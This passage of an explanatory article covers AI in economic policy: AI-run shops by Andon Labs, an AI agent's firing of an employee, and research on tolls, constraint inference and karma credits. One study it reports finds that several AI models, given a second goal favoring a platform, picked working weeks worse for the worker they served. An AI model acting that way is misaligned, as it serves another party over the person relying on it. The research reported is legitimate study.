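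The AI Economist's creators didn't present it as ready for use. A later study with the same framework, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse its simulated policies for use by real governments.

More recent projects replace these workers with language models. *TaxAgent* does this to get more humanlike responses than fixed rules allow. *LLM Economist* (2025) gives 100 simulated workers different personas and has another model set their taxes. The resulting taxes were close to those calculated with a standard economic formula. This comparison tests the results against theory, which the model may have learned from its training data, so it provides little evidence about whether real workers would respond the same way.

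*LLM Economist* also acknowledges that its workers have fixed skills and adjust their labor instantly. Real workers may need time to adjust, as Illinois households did with electricity, and many can't get the hours they want. A simulation that leaves out both problems could make a tax look much more disruptive in its first year than it would be.

### Shops run by AI agents

An AI agent that manages a workplace deals with real people, who can tell it about their limits. The best-known cases come from Andon Labs, an AI safety startup that opens businesses as experiments. These cases are anecdotes about a handful of employees, and many of the details come from the company itself.

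In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and told it to open a profitable shop. Luna chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It was less reliable at scheduling. Moneywise reports that it failed to schedule anyone for the shop's second day, and once scheduled an Andon Labs employee for an early Sunday morning when that person wasn't due to work.

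The company's café in Stockholm has an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a delivery that Mona scheduled for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, although the driver had no key and nobody would be there. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a barista named Grzelczak said the pay was good but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. An employee short of cash might not be able to pay for them.

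Mona did respond when staff explained a problem. It agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after Grzelczak pointed out that they went bad before anyone bought them. Memory was a harder problem. The café ended up with 3,000 rubber gloves, which Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed on the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. She said that Mona completely forgets an old order once it drops out of that text (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona could forget a holiday request the same way. Ordinary scheduling software has much less information about a worker's life, but it keeps a record of the days she has blocked out.

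### The first firing

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. Luna's handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. But Luna had lost track of the handbook and formally recorded only six of the late arrivals, according to TechFeed.

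Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its rules. Luna first recommended a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after a staff member told it that the employee had already received warnings, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at the company then reviewed and carried out the decision.

Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna had given the employee warnings and arranged extra training, so some of the delay may have been patience. But an agent that forgets its attendance policy is as lenient with someone who oversleeps as with someone whose bus is late, and that leniency can end as soon as somebody reminds it of the policy.

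Human oversight also limits what we can learn from these cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay. Hanna Petersson said the company would have stepped in if Mona had offered low wages, but an owner who cared only about profit might not. Neither business had shown a profit when reporters wrote about them.

### When an agent chooses someone's hours

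An agent can also work for the employee. A driver might let an assistant on her phone decide which shifts to accept. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) ask in *Welfare-Opaque Income* how this would affect income taxes.

Economists often assume that people choose their own hours and stop when another hour is no longer worth the take-home pay. If a small tax increase leads someone to drop her last hour, she loses almost nothing, because that hour was barely worth working. The main loss is the tax the government would have collected on it.

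This reasoning fails if an agent chose the hours. Suppose a driver earns $20 an hour and keeps $16 after tax. The table shows what happens if she works one hour less, counting a dollar the same whoever gets it.

| Who chose her hours | Cost to her of the last hour | Her gain from dropping it | Tax lost | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did | $16 | $0 | $4 | −$4 |
| An agent that gives her too much work | $22 | $6 | $4 | +$2 |
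| An agent that gives her too little | $10 | −$6 | $4 | −$10 |

Working the last hour tires her and means giving up other things, such as an evening with her son. A tax office could see the same income in all three cases, and the same fall in income when the tax rises. Zhang and colleagues prove that no one can tell such cases apart, even with complete data on incomes and how they respond to taxes. An agent could cause the problem without a hidden motive, by misunderstanding when she is able to work.

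They also tested how five AI models would choose. Each model saw a table of 27 possible working weeks, from 5 to 70 hours, with the take-home pay, unmet needs and fatigue for each, and a score that combined them. When told to act as a faithful assistant and maximize the score, the models picked the best week in all 450 runs. The researchers then added a second goal that favored completing more work for a platform.

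| Model | Runs that still picked the best week, out of 720 | Average change in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 711 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | 684 | −0.07 |
| GLM | 635 | −0.70 |
| GPT-mini | 513 | +1.54 |
| Qwen | 496 | +0.15 |

Qwen's average change was small because large increases and decreases offset each other. GPT-mini and Qwen added hours mainly for the two lowest-paid workers, by an average of 4.4 and 3.1 hours a week. Zhang and colleagues think the models may have given extra weight to unmet basic needs. If so, they would give a driver behind on her rent more work than was good for her by the experiment's own score. GLM mostly cut hours for the highest-paid worker.

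These recommendations are about invented workers, and a real person could reject them. In a follow-up test that points to a more basic difficulty, the models put the best week first in all 89 usable answers when the table included the score. When it gave only the facts about pay, needs and fatigue, they did so in 3 of 89, because they had no information on how much the worker minded being tired.

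Income was an imperfect guide to what people wanted long before AI agents existed, because employers set many people's hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest surveying people about how many hours they would like to work, which could help whether a manager or an agent makes the schedule.

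## How can a system allow for what people cannot change?

A city could find out how many drivers can respond to a toll before it charges anyone. In the earlier example, 1,000 cars used the road to the hospital, and the software predicted that a $5 toll would remove 200 of them, but it removed only 80. Suppose the city had first picked 100 drivers at random and offered each of them $5 for every morning they stayed off the road. About 8 would have accepted on a typical day, compared with the 20 the software predicted. The city could then have aimed for 920 cars instead of 800, and the cleaner would have paid $5 instead of $12.50. The trial would have cost her nothing, since she would only have missed a reward.

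### Measuring how hard it is to change

*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind in Nairobi. Some Kenyan lenders use phone records to decide who gets a loan, which gives borrowers a reason to change how they use their phones. The researchers recruited 1,557 people to install an app that recorded their calls, texts and other activity. In some weeks participants got the same payment whatever they did. In other weeks they got a randomly chosen reward for a single behavior, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call.

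The researchers assumed that people respond to a reward as follows:

$$\text{change in behavior} = \frac{\text{reward per action}}{\text{cost of changing}}$$

The estimated cost of changing behavior was 0.48 for outgoing calls, so a reward of one cent per call would lead to about two more calls a week. For outgoing texts, the cost was about 0.035, so the same reward per text would lead to about 29 more texts a week. If nobody could change a behavior, it would stay the same at every reward, and its estimated cost would rise toward infinity.

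The researchers then used these costs to build a formula that predicted from phone use whether someone had a high income, and they paid people according to the prediction. A standard formula is built on the assumption that people will go on behaving as before. The new one gave less weight to behaviors that were easy to change, such as sending texts. When participants could see the formula, the new one's errors were 5% smaller than the standard one's for income and 12% smaller across all the traits tested. When they couldn't see it, the difference was about 1% or less. Neither formula was very accurate for income, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation.

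A lender wants to rely on behaviors that borrowers can't easily change, but a toll reduces traffic only if drivers can change what they do. A city would therefore use measurements of how easily people can change in the opposite way, putting its charges where people have alternatives. A toll operator that only wanted revenue would charge more where drivers have fewer alternatives, because demand there falls less when the price rises (the inverse elasticity rule).

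Even in a careful trial, if nobody responds, the rewards may just have been too small. Björkegren and colleagues also assumed that someone who finds one behavior unusually easy to change finds every other behavior easy to change too. That doesn't fit the cleaner, who can't move her 7:00 start but can drive for an extra hour on Thursday evening. The method estimates how hard it is to change behavior across a group, so it would improve the city's toll but wouldn't show which drivers can't change their trips.

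Guessing how hard it is for people to change their behavior is cheaper than measuring it, but much less accurate. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and local research staff, how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty, and they generally thought changing would be easier than it was.

### When it pays to reveal a limit

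The cleaner knows why she drives at 7:00, so the city could ask her. Whether she should answer depends on how her answer will affect what she is charged or paid.

Suppose a delivery company values an evening of her work at $100. She has four kinds of evening, all equally common. Working costs her the equivalent of $20 when her son is with his father, $50 when his grandmother can look after him, and $80 or $85 when she needs a babysitter. She accepts any offer that covers her cost, and the company sets her pay to maximize its profit.

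| What the company knows | What it pays | Her average gain | Company's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her evenings | $50 | $7.50 | $25.00 |
| Which evenings need a babysitter | $85 on those, $50 on others | $8.75 | $32.50 |
| Which evenings her son is with his father | $20 on those, $50 on others | $0 | $32.50 |

She gains by telling the company about the babysitter, because it then pays enough for her to work on the hard evenings, but she loses by telling it about the easy ones. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that people do better by revealing a fact that picks out their hardest tasks and worse by revealing one that picks out their easiest. Revealing the hardest tasks helps only if the work is valuable enough for the company to pay for them, but not so valuable that it already does.

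The advice reverses when the cleaner is buying something. She will pay more for the 6:15 bus because her shift is fixed, so she should hide that constraint from a profit-maximizing bus company. For the same reason, a driver whose rent is due on Friday shouldn't tell the app about the deadline.

A third option is to give a deliberately unreliable answer. A survey tool could pass on the true answer with some fixed probability and a random one otherwise, so the company learns something about its workers but can't be sure about any one of them. Wang and colleagues show that this can leave both the worker and the company better off than if the worker had hidden the fact completely. They also applied their model to Uber and Lyft trips in Boston, imagining a rival company trying to lure drivers away from Lyft. The drivers would gain if the rival knew the distance of each trip, but lose if it knew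 only which trips were very short.

The model assumes that nobody lies. If the city offered a discount to drivers with fixed shifts, flexible drivers would have a reason to claim that their shifts were fixed too. The hospital could confirm the cleaner's hours directly, which would prevent most false claims and save her from having to prove anything. She would need a guarantee that the city would use her hours only to lower her charge and wouldn't pass them to companies that could raise their prices. She would also need protection against losing hours at work after she mentions childcare, which laws that require notice of shifts don't provide by themselves.

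### Asking workers about shifts

In *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021), Lee, Nigam and colleagues explored how scheduling software could take account of workers' well-being. They built a web tool that learned people's preferences by asking them to rank options or choose between pairs, and interviewed 25 workers as they used it. Some options described shifts by day, start time and length, while others described co-workers, including one who had received fewer hours because of childcare or health care. Software could use such answers to learn how far staff think a scheduler should allow for a colleague's limits.

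The exercise gave workers a sense of empowerment, but interviews can't show whether the resulting rosters would be better. Rankings also may not distinguish a constraint from a preference. A parent who ranks Sunday morning last may dislike the shift or may have nobody to look after the children, and software that uses only the ranking could still assign it to them when nobody else is available. A separate box for "cannot work" would fix this, as long as the parent didn't lose other shifts by ticking it.

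Answers also go out of date, as the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) warns. A cleaner whose sister moves away may suddenly lose her Saturday childcare, so she needs to be able to change her answer quickly. IFOW also asks how a system should decide when preferences conflict, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

### Working out constraints from behavior

Asking people about their constraints is impractical if they don't trust the system or if there are too many possible constraints to list. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) proposes inferring constraints from people's behavior by finding attractive options that nobody takes. The method starts with a model of how people would behave without constraints. It then repeatedly adds the constraint that rules out as much of this expected behavior as possible without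 ruling out anything people actually did, and stops when another constraint would barely improve the fit.

They tested it with 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The software divided the floor into one-foot squares and compared the volunteers' paths with the paths people took when the floor was clear. It detected an obstacle in the middle, but missed some blocked squares and wrongly marked three open ones as blocked.

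The method needs that earlier record of people walking freely to distinguish a blocked square from one that is just unpleasant to walk on, since people avoid both.

The same problem arises with the cleaner's 20 mornings. Suppose the model predicts that someone with ordinary tastes would drive at 9:00 on 60% of days. The chance that such a person would drive at 7:00 on all 20 days is about one in 90 million, so the method would conclude that the cleaner cannot drive at 9:00. But if she could and disliked it enough to do so only 1% of the time, the chance would be 82%. If she could not drive at 9:00, it would be 100%. A planner who initially thought these two explanations equally likely would end up only 55% confident that she was constrained. More mornings would help rule out a dislike of that strength, but a stronger one could always explain them too, whereas a call to the hospital would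 settle the question.

The method can also miss a real constraint because of a single exception, since the software can learn a constraint only if every recorded action respects it. If the cleaner drives in at 9:00 once for a training day, the software can no longer conclude that 9:00 is unavailable. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement in later work.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to situations where people can't be sure how their choices will turn out. It estimates both people's constraints and how much risk they will accept. That could matter if a bus is late one morning in ten, because someone who could lose her job for being late might never take it, even though it is available.

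### Limiting the damage when the model is wrong

A city that can't find out who is constrained can still limit the harm its software does. In the earlier example, the software kept raising the toll from $5 toward $12.50 because traffic stayed above its target. A ceiling of $8 would have saved the cleaner $4.50 a day and left the city with a net gain of $128 a day instead of a loss of $250. But a ceiling can be too low. If each car did $15 of harm, an $8 limit would leave too many cars on the road.

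Limiting how fast the toll can rise gives weaker protection. If the toll could rise by only $1 a month, it would take five months to reach $10, where the city's net gain disappears. That would give officials time to notice the problem and drivers time to look for alternatives. But if nobody stepped in, the toll would still end up near $12.50.

A stop rule treats a weak response as a warning. The city could require the software to stop raising the toll if an increase produced less than half the predicted drop in traffic. When the toll went from $5 to $8, the software predicted a drop of 120 cars, but the actual drop was only 48. If daily traffic typically varied by about 30 cars, comparing 20 days before the increase with 20 days after would be enough to distinguish the actual drop from the predicted one. The city could then return the toll to $5 while someone investigated, saving the 600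 fixed drivers $1,800 a day.

The same rule would have flagged the first $5 toll, even though that was the best toll. So a weak response should lead to a review of the model and its target rather than an automatic price cut. The rule could also stop a policy too early, since people can often respond more once they have had time to adjust. If the operator wants revenue, a regulator has to impose the rule, because the operator would welcome drivers who keep paying.

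### Choosing the fairest of several good tolls

Different tolls can produce the same traffic. Suppose everyone has to drive to work and can take either of two roads. Only the difference between the tolls affects which road people take, so charging $4 on one and nothing on the other leads to the same choices as charging $6 and $2, and every driver pays $2 less.

In *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) use this freedom to design tolls for the San Francisco Bay Area. They first find every set of tolls that would minimize total travel time, then pick the one that best balances the average change in people's costs against the gap between groups. They measure the gap by comparing the percentage change in each group's travel costs relative to having no tolls.

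One model covers the main freeways between 17 locations and divides drivers into three groups by how much they value their time. The existing $7 bridge tolls make total travel time in the model slightly longer than it would be with no tolls. If any freeway can have a toll but every group pays the same amount, total travel time is shortest, but the tolls raise the most money and are less fair than the existing ones. If tolls can also differ between groups, total travel time is just as short, each group's combined time and money costs are lower than under the existing tolls, and the burden is more equal. The possible time savings are small, however, because total travel time with no tolls is only about 4% above the minimum.

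The model assumes everyone will keep driving, which is true of the cleaner but not of many other commuters. It also uses neighborhood income to estimate how people value their time, so it treats the cleaner the same as a neighbor on similar pay who can start work whenever she likes. A city could instead apply the method to people with fixed and flexible hours, if it could tell them apart. Leaving some lanes toll-free, as Hall proposes for State Route 91, is a simpler way to protect the cleaner and doesn't require identifying her.

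### Letting some drivers skip the queue

Cities can also divide up road space without charging for it. A simple quota, such as a weekly driving ban, would make the cleaner miss a shift, but a richer driver may be able to get around it. Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues (2022) note in *CARMA* that limits based on license plates in China led wealthy people to buy extra cars.

Another approach is to let some vehicles skip the queue. In *Impacts of Metering-Based Dynamic Priority Schemes*, Lamotte, de Palma and Geroliminis (2020) study a road where traffic signals hold back ordinary cars while priority cars go past. If all drivers are alike and the city chooses the priority cars at random, the rush hour lasts as long as before. Drivers with priority gain, and the others bear the same cost of queuing and arriving at the wrong time as they did before. In a basic version of the model, the total cost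 of congestion falls by as much as 25%.

That result does not hold when some people are less flexible than others. When no one has priority, flexible drivers tend to travel early or late and leave the busiest times to people who need them. A random draw gives some of those flexible drivers a fast trip at the busiest time, so they take places that people like the cleaner would have had. Lamotte and colleagues prove that among drivers without priority, everyone except the most flexible group is worse off.

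They also simulated drivers with three levels of flexibility and different preferred arrival times. Giving priority to 70% of cars reduced total costs by 45.6%, but about a quarter of people were worse off, the worst-affected driver by the equivalent of 34.5 minutes of queuing. When only 20% of cars had priority, two-thirds of people were worse off, but none by more than about two minutes.

Choosing the priority cars deliberately works better than choosing them at random. The researchers suggest giving priority to carpools on roads and, in crowded stations, to pregnant women and older people, for whom waiting is especially hard. If a tenth of cars carry four people and the rest carry one, and everyone has the same schedule preferences, giving priority to the four-person cars saves about three times as much as giving it to the same number of cars at random. The Auckland cleaner who shared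 a car with four colleagues would qualify, but a cleaner who drives alone would qualify only if the city also gave priority to people with fixed shifts.

### Credits that money can't buy

Elokda and colleagues propose a system of credits called karma. The road has a fast lane with no queue and a slow lane with a queue. Every commuter starts with the same amount of karma and can bid some of it each day to use the fast lane at a particular time. The highest bidders get in and give up the karma they bid. At the end of the day, the system shares that karma equally among all commuters. Nobody can buy or sell karma, but a commuter can save it by using the slow lane on ordinary days, then bid it on a morning when being late would be a serious problem.

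In simulations with 9,000 commuters, karma reduced queuing by 20% and travel costs by 30%, almost exactly as much as the best toll on the fast lane. But when a fifth of commuters were rich and the rest poor, only the rich used the fast lane under the toll, while the poor queued for an average of 37 minutes. With karma, both groups used the fast lane in proportion to their numbers and queued for the same length of time.

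The closest match to the cleaner is a group of commuters whose trips are equally urgent every day. The toll didn't help them, because other people making their most urgent trips always outbid them. Karma helped them, but less than it helped people who were rarely in a hurry and could save their credits. The fast lane had only a fifth of the road's capacity, so someone who needed to be on time every morning would still spend most mornings in the queue.

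Elokda and colleagues' fairness measure also hides some of the cleaner's need. They compare each trip's urgency with the traveler's own average, on the grounds that one person's urgency can't be compared with another's. If every trip is urgent for the cleaner, none stands out, and she looks the same as someone who is never in a hurry.

The proof that karma makes everyone better off than having no policy assumes that all commuters want to arrive at the same time and are equally flexible. The guarantee may not hold for people with fixed shifts, because random priority also seemed harmless until Lamotte and colleagues allowed flexibility to vary. When the karma researchers simulated different desired arrival times, everyone still gained. But a small group who wanted to arrive when the road was empty never needed to spend karma, and would have ended up with nearly all of it if the system hadn't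 capped their balances.

A variation called CARMA+ gives commuters up to four times as much karma if they travel early or late in the rush hour instead of in the middle. In a simulation where everyone had the same preferred arrival time and flexibility, it reduced queuing by a further 36% compared with the best toll. But real commuters with flexible hours could collect the extra karma just by leaving earlier, then use it to outbid the cleaner on days when they wanted to arrive at 7:00.
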